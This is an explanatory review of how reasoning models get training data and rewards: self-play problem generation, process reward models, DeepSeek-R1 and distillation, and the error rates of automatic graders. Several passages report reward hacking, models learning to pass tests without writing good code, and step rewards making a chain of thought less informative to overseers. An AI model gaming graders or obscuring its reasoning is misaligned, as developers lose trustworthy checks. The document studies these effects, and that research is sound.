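*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how R-Zero generates training questions using two copies of the same model. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one several times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty for repetitive wording. Before the penalty, a question earns 0.5 if half the answers agree and 0.1 if nine in ten do. The Solver then trains on the questions, using its own most common answer to each as the reference answer. The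 two copies take turns training.

Li and colleagues compared several such methods on seven mathematics tests:

| Training | Average, 4-billion-parameter model | Average, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method, three rounds | 50.7% | 55.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method, five rounds | 52.6% | 56.5% |

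The gains are real, but R-Zero's didn't last. Its scores typically levelled off or fell back towards the base model's after the third round, which is only about 45 training steps for the Solver, at 15 per round.

Li and colleagues blame a lack of variety that R-Zero's penalty fails to detect. The penalty compares the wording of questions within a batch. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits is worded differently from one about cars and wheels, but the same calculation solves both. During training, the penalty fell even as this kind of repetition rose. Their method translates each question into a short program and penalises similarity to the programs for all earlier questions. This kept the mathematics scores rising for five rounds, although the smaller model's average on three general reasoning tests stayed at about 31% over the last two.

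In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, with 200 rounds and a proof checker as the grader. They began with 5,000 machine-translated Lean problems and removed about a third because another model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. One copy of the model, the Solver, tried to prove the rest. For each problem it hadn't yet solved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related one. A third copy, the Guide, scored each new problem on how relevant it was and how cleanly it was stated.

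After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter Solver had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved with four tries at each. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on these problems throughout the run, so ordinary RL on the same problems is a fairer comparison. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run and estimated that their method would level off at a solve rate 7% higher than ordinary RL's.

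They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- Without the Guide, the problem-setter drifted towards long, tangled theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. The Solver had more solvable problems to train on but solved slightly fewer of the original ones.
- When the problem-setter also didn't see the unsolved problems, it still produced many difficult ones, but the Solver did no better than with ordinary RL.
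- When the problem-setter received no training, the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it could produce, and the number of useful problems fell.

The fitted curve for the full method levels off at 67.1% of the original problems solved, which leaves about a third unsolved however long the training lasts. The estimate without the Guide is 65.5%, and since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points, the Guide's benefit may be small.

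*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, also reports that models trained on their own problems and labels reliably beat the base model, then level off below models trained with correct external labels. A rough comparison across papers is consistent with this. On MATH test problems, Li and colleagues' method raised a 4-billion-parameter model from about 68% to 79%, while Xu and colleagues' run on 7,500 ordinary MATH problems raised the same base model from about 66% to 86%. However, Xu and colleagues' run was much longer, and its training problems closely resembled the test problems.

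*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop can't add information on its own. The argument applies most directly to R-Zero, where one model produces the questions, the reference answers and the attempts. It is weaker when a proof checker or another program grades the attempts, because each result can correct a mistake the model made.

AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, using only the rules to determine who had won. Hubert and colleagues explain that mathematics is harder to learn this way because it has no equivalent of a game's starting position, from which self-play can reach every other position. Someone therefore has to supply a wide range of statements to prove.

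### Setting problems beyond the setter's own ability

Making a problem is sometimes much easier than solving it, so a model can set problems that it can't yet solve. It would have little to learn from problems it could already solve. For example, it is easy to multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027, but someone who sees only the product and tries the primes in order has to rule out 168 of them before reaching 1,009. The setter knows the answer from the start, and checking it takes one multiplication.

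Zeng and colleagues built several families of problems that are easier to make than to solve. Their program makes a Sudoku puzzle by blanking out cells in a finished grid, and an integration problem by differentiating a function. SWE-smith similarly makes problems by inserting faults into software, which is usually easier than finding them.

A model can set problems that it can't solve, for example by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors, but these problems may not be useful for training. If the primes have 300 digits each, no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time, so the model being trained would fail every attempt. With much smaller primes it would sometimes succeed, but it would mostly get better at careful division.

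Generated problems also need a trustworthy answer or checker. R-Zero takes the Solver's most common answer as the reference answer, which becomes unreliable when questions get too hard. If the Solver finds the right answer to a question 30% of the time and makes the same mistake 40% of the time, the mistake will usually become the reference answer and be rewarded. A proof checker avoids this problem, even for statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

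Problems that are easy to make and check but hard to solve are harder to identify outside mathematics and code. Even within those subjects, Zeng and colleagues found that frontier models often struggled to design families of such problems, because designing them usually requires expert knowledge.

Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that easier problems can be more useful than harder ones. Ordinary RL never solved 1,346 of their original problems. Their method trains a model on simpler problems related to the unsolved ones, and the model eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346, though another run of ordinary RL might also have solved a few. However, people had written the original problems, and when the model set itself problems without aiming at the originals, it did no better than with ordinary RL.

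### Many instances, fewer skills

Generation has made the supply of individual problems, each with its own numbers or wording, unlimited. But any number of problems from one generator can all exercise the same few skills, meaning abilities that carry over from one problem to another, such as working backwards from a goal or checking a case that seems impossible.

An example from SCALER shows how easily a generated problem can stop testing the skill the original required. The contest problem gives a list of numbers and lets the contestant reverse the signs in one stretch at the start and one at the end to make the total as large as possible. This takes some thought when the list contains negative numbers. But the generator that Xu and colleagues print in their paper produces only positive numbers, so the best choice is to reverse nothing and the task becomes adding up the list.

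The automatic checks would accept this generator, because the known solutions agree and the totals vary. Raising the difficulty would only make the list longer. The printed code may be a simplified version, since it fails on lists of more than 99 numbers while the stated difficulty levels go up to 318. Even if it is, any automatically generated family of problems could have the same weakness.

Counting families gives a better idea of variety than counting instances, but it still overstates the number of skills, because families overlap. Adding families brings diminishing returns, which suggests that they don't all add equally useful new skills. Xu and colleagues increased the number of families from 8 to 2,739 and describe the gains as incremental. Zhang reports a similar pattern for Agent-World, a system that generates tasks in which agents use software tools. Its average score roughly doubled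 over the first few hundred environments, then levelled off.

Rewriting existing problems has the same limitation. Yu and colleagues list methods that turn a problem into logically equivalent variants. These variants may stop a model from relying on familiar wording, but they add no new line of reasoning. The more varied sources described above all begin with something people made, such as contest problems, software projects or theorems.

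### How far the gains transfer

The best test of whether generated problems teach general skills is performance on tasks that the generator didn't produce. RLVE does fairly well by this standard, since its model improved by 3.37 points on six outside tests. The 50 unseen families are weaker evidence because the same people wrote them and the training families. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a frontier model may already have most of the skills that these puzzles teach.

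SCALER's results are more mixed. Its 4-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, up from 51.6% before training. But training on 7,500 ordinary mathematics problems raised the score to 69.2%, so using generated problems instead added less than a point. The advantage was larger on a set of especially hard reasoning tasks, 14.6% against 10.0%.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. Endless Terminals greatly improved models on its own generated tasks, but Zhang reports that scores on TerminalBench 2.0, a human-written test of the same kind of work, stayed low unless the model had supervised fine-tuning first. Conversely, generated tasks may resemble the test closely enough to inflate the score. Zhang notes that developers rarely measure this overlap beyond excluding a few projects or comparing dates.

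Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code, puzzles and software tools, where a program can grade the result. Zeng and colleagues regard creative writing and open-ended research as an unsolved case for generators like theirs. A program can't compute the reward in those fields, and the difficulty is also hard to control because the problems lack a clear structure to vary.

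## Records of reasoning steps from experts and from models

When no program can grade an answer, developers can still show a model records of how people reach good answers. These records may be scarcer than problems, because experts rarely write down how they think.

There are two kinds of process data. *Worked reasoning* is the text that a person or a model wrote while working toward an answer, and developers use it for supervised fine-tuning. *Step labels* mark which steps in a piece of reasoning are right, and developers use them to train a grader that can score a model's attempts step by step.

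Suppose the task is to find two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. Worked reasoning might be: "Try 4 and 6. Their product is 24, which is too big, so the numbers must be further apart. Try 3 and 7. Their product is 21." A step labeller would read someone else's attempt and mark each line, for example the first two as right and the third as wrong. Writing the reasoning takes someone who can solve the problem and is willing to record the whole process, while labelling only takes someone who can follow the attempt and spot the mistake.

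### Why expert reasoning might be scarce

A textbook would probably print only the answer, 3 and 7, with a line to confirm it. It would leave out the failed guess, although the failure is what showed where to look next. The argument that such omissions hold back AI reasoning has three premises:

1. Experts publish their results and leave out their false starts.
2. Models need records of false starts, and of how people recover from them, to learn to reason.
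3. Nothing except experts can supply these records.

The claim about what experts publish seems largely true. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written answers often omit explicit reflection and verification. But some working is published. DeepSeek pre-trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and infers from the amount of mathematics and code in them that they contained a lot of written reasoning.

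The claim that models need to see false starts has some intuitive appeal. A model fine-tuned only on clean solutions has practised continuing only from correct lines, so when it makes a mistake, it has to continue from a wrong line without having trained on that. Experiments would have to show whether it needs other people's mistakes to learn to recover, or can learn from its own.

### Labelling steps by hand

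Before reasoning models existed, much of the interest was in labels on individual reasoning steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared two kinds of trained grader. An *outcome reward model* learns from whether each solution's final answer was right, and a *process reward model* learns from step labels.

PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, or roughly 11 labels per solution. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions step by step, and human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included those that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers who built the dataset used labels only up to the first mistake in a solution.

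Labelling was expensive, so the team chose solutions whose labels would improve the grader most. It favoured solutions that the current grader scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because the grader must have scored at least one of their steps incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, this method made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gives each of ten steps a 95% chance of being right, the solution scores about 0.60. Lightman and colleagues tested the model by having it pick the best of many solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The solution it picked had the right answer 78.2% of the time.

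They also tested both graders on 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions to choose from for each question:

| Method of choosing a solution | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 72.9% |

This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two graders learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment, the team trained graders on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Graders trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data, although the labels came from the large process reward model instead of people.

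Lightman and colleagues tested only how well graders choose among finished solutions. They chose not to use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show that rewarding steps produces a better reasoner. They also note that an earlier study found little difference between the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems, which need fewer steps.

Hand labelling is also hard to extend to other subjects. *StepWiser* (2025) describes the effort behind PRM800K as generally infeasible for larger, more varied and more difficult collections.

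### Labelling steps by sampling continuations

A model can label reasoning steps without human annotators if the final answer is known. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after that step, has a model called the completer finish it several times, and counts how many of the continuations reach the right answer.

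Suppose a shop sells pens at three for £2, and the question is how much 12 pens cost. An attempt correctly works out that 12 pens make four groups of three, then calculates 4 × 2 as 6 and answers £6. The completer might produce these results, with eight continuations from each point:

| Cut-off point | Continuations reaching £8 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
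| After "four groups of three" | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| After "4 × 2 = 6" | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | No |
| After "the answer is £6" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. Here one continuation corrected the multiplication error, so the hard label marks a wrong step as right. Using more continuations makes such a recovery more likely. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and found that the hard labels matched 86% of the hand labels with four continuations, and a smaller share with more.

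Sampling also takes a lot of computing power. Checking every step of a 16-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search. The method first samples continuations from the middle of the solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, it looks for the first mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Repeatedly halving a 16-step solution takes about four checks, or 32 continuations.

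Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used their grader for RL. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model after each step, which raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1% and on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. An outcome reward model raised the scores to 81.8% and 31.3%, so it improved accuracy about three-fifths as much as the step rewards did. Both graders were trained models, and the experiment didn't include a plain check of the final answer, which DeepSeek later used.

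Labels from sampling look worse when the aim is to find mistakes. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders at Alibaba on labels from three sources. In one test, each grader had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. In the other, it had to choose the best of eight solutions.

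| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding mistakes (F1 score) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score is high only if a grader does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. The grader trained on human labels scored higher than the one trained on sampled labels, with less than a third as much data, and its advantage was greatest on hard problems. On the hardest set, it found the first mistake in 29.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 12.1% for the other grader.

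Zhang and colleagues explain that sampling measures the chance of eventually getting the right answer, not whether the current step is right. The model completing the solution can recover from a mistake if it is strong, or fail after a sound step if it is weak. They improved the data by keeping only solutions where sampling and the larger model agreed on the location of the mistake. This left about 40% of the solutions, and a grader trained on them found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the larger model's labels. *SCAN* (2025) also aims to reduce the noise in sampled labels and the computing power needed to produce them.

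The ranking reversed when the graders chose among eight solutions, but the differences were small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. This test counts choosing a solution with the right answer as a success even if the reasoning is wrong, so it doesn't measure the main advantage of the human labels, which is that they teach a grader to recognise bad reasoning.

DeepSeek considered process reward models for R1 but dropped them for three reasons given in *DeepSeek-R1*. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and a trained grader leads to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism of learned step graders and replaces them with programs. Each step uses a predefined operation,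 and a program checks that the step fits the operation's declared inputs and outputs. This requires no labeling, but the check can pass a well-formed step that is pointless.

### Learning to reason without records

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the main evidence that a model doesn't need a collection of expert reasoning. DeepSeek instructed it to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. During RL, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a single attempt at each problem, it also reached 95.9% on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. This shows that outcome rewards can produce high accuracy, but not that they are better than step labels, because R1-Zero started from a newer base model than Lightman and colleagues used.

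During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. Many of the model's own attempts contained mistakes, and RL reinforced the ones in which it recovered and reached the right answer. Only the final answer indicated whether a recovery had worked.

One objection is that the base model had already been trained on reasoning written by others. DeepSeek reports that some web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't include them deliberately. To test whether this mattered, it ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematical model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. On the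 2025 AIME, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment makes it unlikely that RL only works on models that have seen the output of earlier reasoning models. But every base model has seen some human reasoning in its pre-training data, and the experiment can't rule out that this plays a role. R1-Zero is therefore evidence only that RL doesn't need a specially collected set of records.

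The size of the starting model also matters. DeepSeek first tried RL on general models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME results did not improve meaningfully. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves. RL worked well once DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, so pre-training on a large amount of mathematics may partly make up for small size.

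### Why R1 still used worked examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an attempt. The model was also weak at tasks outside its training, such as following detailed instructions. DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on several thousand worked examples before starting RL for R1. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to make a better product.

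These examples mostly came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several attempts at each of several thousand problems and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, which changed the presentation more than the reasoning. A language model then rewrote the rest, using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.

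DeepSeek's scores at each stage show what the examples changed:

| Stage | 2024 AIME | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Base model fine-tuned on the worked examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| After RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 800,000 further examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Final R1, after more RL | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Starting from worked examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it matched R1-Zero at mathematics only after RL and a second round of fine-tuning. About 600,000 of the 800,000 further examples were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek collected by having its partly trained model make many attempts and keeping the correct ones. So where answers are easy to check, worked reasoning can come from models as well as experts, because a model that can already solve problems can write as many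 examples as its developer wants to pay for.

In the second row of the table, only a few thousand examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any RL. Once good reasoning has been written down, a capable model can learn much of the ability from a fairly small sample.

### Copying reasoning from a stronger model

The s1 project built an even smaller collection of 1,000 varied and difficult questions, each with a full record of reasoning. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) cite s1 and a similar project, LIMO, as evidence that small, high-quality sets are often enough for fine-tuning. They used a version of the s1 collection in which DeepSeek-R1 had written all of the reasoning.

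Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models by fine-tuning them on its 800,000 examples, with no RL. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter base model by RL for more than 10,000 steps. That model reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score.

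These results show what it takes to copy an ability, but much less about what it takes to create one, because most of the work was done before the copying began. R1's developers had already used millions of attempts to find which ways of reasoning lead to right answers, and each record of R1's reasoning contains some of what they found. The 1,000 examples in the s1 collection were easy to produce only because a model that could write them already existed.

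A laboratory that already has the best model has no better one to copy. It can distil its own models into smaller ones, or turn their successful attempts into training examples, as DeepSeek did. But neither method directly supplies a solution to a problem that all its models fail to solve. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

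Whether training on another model's reasoning helps also depends on the model being trained. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on R1's reasoning from the s1 collection, and its average on four mathematics tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. A model of the same size released by the collection's creators scored 11.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, in which a fairly weak model imitates the surface of long, complicated examples without learning the reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a much larger set of examples, scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME. More examples may therefore solve the problem, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

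A student model may learn from its teacher mainly how to work through problems. Deng and colleagues cite research in which models learned successfully from worked reasoning that contained factual errors, and other studies that emphasize the reasoning's logical structure over its correctness. If so, a few examples could teach a capable model to check its work and try alternatives, but they wouldn't give it knowledge it lacked.

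### Problems the model almost never solves

Worked steps are still clearly useful on problems so hard that, in nearly every group of attempts, all the attempts fail, which leaves ordinary RL with nothing to learn from. Showing the model part of a solution can make the problem easier without changing the final answer that the grader checks.

In an invented example, a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If the developer supplies the first seven steps, the model has to complete only three, so its pass rate rises to 12.5% and about 88% of groups contain a success. The developer can then remove the supplied steps one by one as the model improves.

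R³, a method from 2024, starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the starting point back. It needs only one good solution to each problem and a grader for the final answer.

Deng and colleagues' method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning, rewards each step for resembling the corresponding step in an expert's solution. Here the "expert" is a stronger model. The method works as follows:

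1. DeepSeek-R1 supplies a solution in numbered steps. A solution with six steps becomes five exercises. In each one, the model sees the problem and the steps so far, and has to write the next step.
2. The model makes several attempts at the exercise. In each attempt, it first reasons in its own words and then writes the step.
3. A program compares the step with the expert's and gives a score between 0 and 1. It ignores the model's private reasoning. An attempt in the wrong format scores −1.
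4. The usual RL update follows, but it leaves out exercises on which all attempts score nearly the same.

The score for a step is:

R = 2M / T

M is the amount of text that appears in both steps in the same order, and T is the combined length of the two steps. A step identical to the expert's scores 1, and one that shares no text with it scores 0.

Suppose the problem is to solve 3x > 2x + 1, and the expert's next step is "subtract 2x from both sides". Counting in whole words for simplicity, possible steps would score as follows:

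| Model's step | Matching words (M) | Total words (T) | Score | Is the step right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "subtract 2x from each side" | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | Yes |
| "move 2x to the left" | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | Yes |
| "subtract 2x from one side" | 3 | 10 | 0.6 | No |

The program compares only the wording, so the mistaken step scores as high as the first correct one and three times as high as the second. The score is therefore only a rough measure of quality, and it penalises a good approach that the expert didn't take. Its advantage is that it varies between attempts even when none would have led to the right answer.

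Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1 collection with several methods and averaged the results on four mathematics tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 16.6% |
| RL with a reward for the final answer | 24.5% |
| RL with a reward for resembling the expert's whole solution | 25.9% |
| R³ | 26.6% |
| Supervised Reinforcement Learning | 27.6% |
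| Supervised Reinforcement Learning, then RL on final answers | 28.3% |

Ordinary RL achieved nothing on these problems, which fits the explanation that the model hardly ever solved them. The methods that used expert steps in RL did slightly better. Two of the four tests have only 30 questions each, so one more right answer can raise a score by more than 3 points. The 27.6% figure is also doubtful, because the individual scores Deng and colleagues list for their method average 26.9%, which would put it barely ahead of R³. Without the rule that leaves out uninformative exercises, their method scored 24.7%, about the same as the untrained model.

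Results on software repair were stronger. Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 successful repairs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises in which a model had to give the next command. When told which files to change, a 7-billion-parameter coding model fixed 5.8% of the faults in a standard test before training on the exercises and 14.8% afterwards. A similar model fine-tuned on complete repairs fixed 8.4%, though it had learned from a different collection. When the models also had to find the right files, the first fixed 3.2% before training and 8.6% afterwards, and the second fixed 4.2%.

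Research from 2026 also uses records of reasoning to train models on hard problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on extra solutions to problems with very low pass rates before starting RL. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* relies on an outline of the reasoning for each problem.

Most of these methods are limited at the frontier, where no stronger model can write the missing steps. Someone has to solve the problem first, so records from human experts could matter most here. These records would need to cover only problems that the best models fail to solve, so a few thousand might be valuable even though millions of ordinary ones would add little. They would also have to divide clearly into steps. Deng and colleagues expect their method to be less effective in fields where expert demonstrations are rare, or where the work depends more on holistic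 intuition than on a sequence of steps.

### What companies buy as expert trajectories

A *trajectory* is a record of everything a person or model did during a task, such as the commands they ran or the buttons they clicked. Barber and Denain report that developers use purchased tasks mainly for RL, but also to produce "gold trajectories", which are successful trajectories that a person has verified. These serve as worked examples for supervised fine-tuning.

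Their interviewees describe fine-tuning as more practical than RL when good examples are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One said demand had been growing for examples in which a model alternates between reasoning and using software tools. Another said laboratories behind the frontier tend to be more interested in fine-tuning than in RL, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. But sellers don't always know how customers use what they buy, so the balance between fine-tuning and RL is unclear.

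Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, a catalogue from a large supplier of training data, offers step-by-step recordings of professionals working in ordinary office software. It also offers tasks with rubrics (written grading criteria) that cover both the final result and the steps an agent took to reach it. The catalogue doesn't show how much of this data laboratories buy.

A recording of someone using a spreadsheet captures each action, and perhaps some mistakes and corrections, but not why the person chose one approach over another unless they explain it. Such recordings could still teach a model how to carry out office work. For tasks where a program can check the result, a model can work out the missing reasoning through its own trial and error. A financial adviser's judgement about a client is harder to recover, because there may be no quick way to tell good reasoning from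 bad.

### A cost of rewarding steps

Rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning also pushes the model to write whatever scores well, which can make its chain of thought less informative about what the model is doing. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it limited this pressure by grading only the final summary, though its safety grader read the reasoning as well. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

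## Rewards when an answer can be checked automatically

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero without step labels because a program could check most of the final answers. A reward based on such a check is called *verifiable*, although the check is less certain than the name implies. It tests something close to what the developer wants, and it can accept a wrong attempt (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

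### What each kind of check certifies

*Answer matching* checks only whether an attempt's final answer agrees with a stored one, so it can reward an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct.

Answer matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²), which are equal but don't match when a program compares them as text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grading errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that such programs accept are right, but the programs recognise only 86–93% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they recognise 35–58%. Depending on its settings, widely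 used checking software accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers rewritten in other forms, across four configurations.

Developers can recover some of this loss by using a small model to recheck only the answers that the program has rejected. One such method in the survey raised scores after training by 2.6–2.8 points and made each training step only 6% longer.

*Software tests* run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing shows that the code works on those inputs. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists (3, 7, 2) and (5, 9). A program that starts from 0 and switches to any larger number it reaches will pass both tests, but it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers.

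More tests catch more of these mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, fell by up to 29% when researchers gave its problems 80 times as many tests. But a program can pass all its ordinary tests and still be hard to read or change. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that many solutions may pass a task's tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs than others. Patel and AJ argue in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that heavy use of tests teaches models to pass tests instead of writing good code.

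A *proof checker* gives the strongest guarantee of the three. It verifies every step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. But it can't check whether that statement means what its writer intended. For example, someone translating a theorem into formal language might accidentally assume that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and a model could earn the reward with a correct proof that has nothing to do with the original theorem.

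Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 defects and proved 398 of them by machine. The defects include statements that are vacuously true, like the one above, and statements that nobody could prove. AlphaProof could still learn from mistranslated statements, but a developer who wants a proof of a particular theorem also has to check that it was translated correctly.

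### Why small errors matter most on hard problems

On a hard problem, most attempts are wrong, so the grader has many chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and 20 are right. If the grader accepts all 20 and also 3% of the 980 wrong ones, it rewards about 29 wrong attempts, and only about 40% of the rewarded attempts are right. If 500 attempts are right instead, the same grader accepts 15 wrong ones, and about 97% of the rewarded attempts are right.

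In general:

share of rewarded attempts that are right = p(1 − n) / [p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the true pass rate, f is the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and n is the share of right attempts that it rejects. With n at 0, the formula gives:

| True pass rate | Grader accepts 1% of wrong attempts | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 2% | 67% | 40% | 17% |
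| 10% | 92% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 99% | 97% | 91% |

If 2% of attempts are right, a grader can accept no more than about 1 in every 440 wrong attempts if nine out of ten rewards are to go to right ones. That pass rate is near the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

False negatives also do the most harm on hard problems. If a grader rejects half of the correct attempts at a problem with a 2% pass rate, the share of 16-attempt groups that contain a rewarded success falls from about 28% to 15%. At a 50% pass rate, nearly every group would still contain one.

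However, a model can learn the right method even if most of its rewards go to wrong attempts. In the example with 20 right attempts, a right attempt earns the reward every time and a wrong one only 3% of the time, so the average update still favours right attempts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training with a single number for the quality of the grader:

J = 1 − n − f

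J is the share of right attempts that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. In a simplified model of training, accuracy rises if J is above 0, falls if J is below 0, and has no consistent direction if J is 0. Grader errors that leave J above 0 slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. In the example, J is 0.97 however hard the problem is.

The analysis assumes that the errors fall on wrong attempts at random. Suppose instead that the 29 wrongly rewarded attempts all contain the same mistake, and that the grader accepts it every time. The mistake then receives the same reward as the right method, and the model makes it more often. Rad and colleagues also find that when several methods are equally good, training in their model settles on the one that was most common at the start, which here would be the mistake.

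### Training with deliberately faulty rewards

Experiments support this distinction between random and repeatable errors. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. They randomly picked some groups of attempts and reversed every test result in them, so failing programs earned the reward meant for passing ones. They then tested the model on 90 other problems with correct grading.

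Reversing up to 20% of the groups changed the model's average score by no more than 1 percentage point compared with normal training. The score was 2 points lower than normal at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the results of a whole group is a fairly mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so reversing 20% of groups leaves the average update with the same direction and 60% of its strength. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. The figure for individual attempts comes from only two runs.

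Some models tolerate far fewer wrong rewards than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems even with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Qwen models may be an unusually easy case, since one of them improved greatly on MATH even with random rewards. Most of the evidence also comes from Qwen models, which are used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model.

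The balance between false negatives and false positives also matters. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, accuracy was 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, according to Gupta and Joshi.

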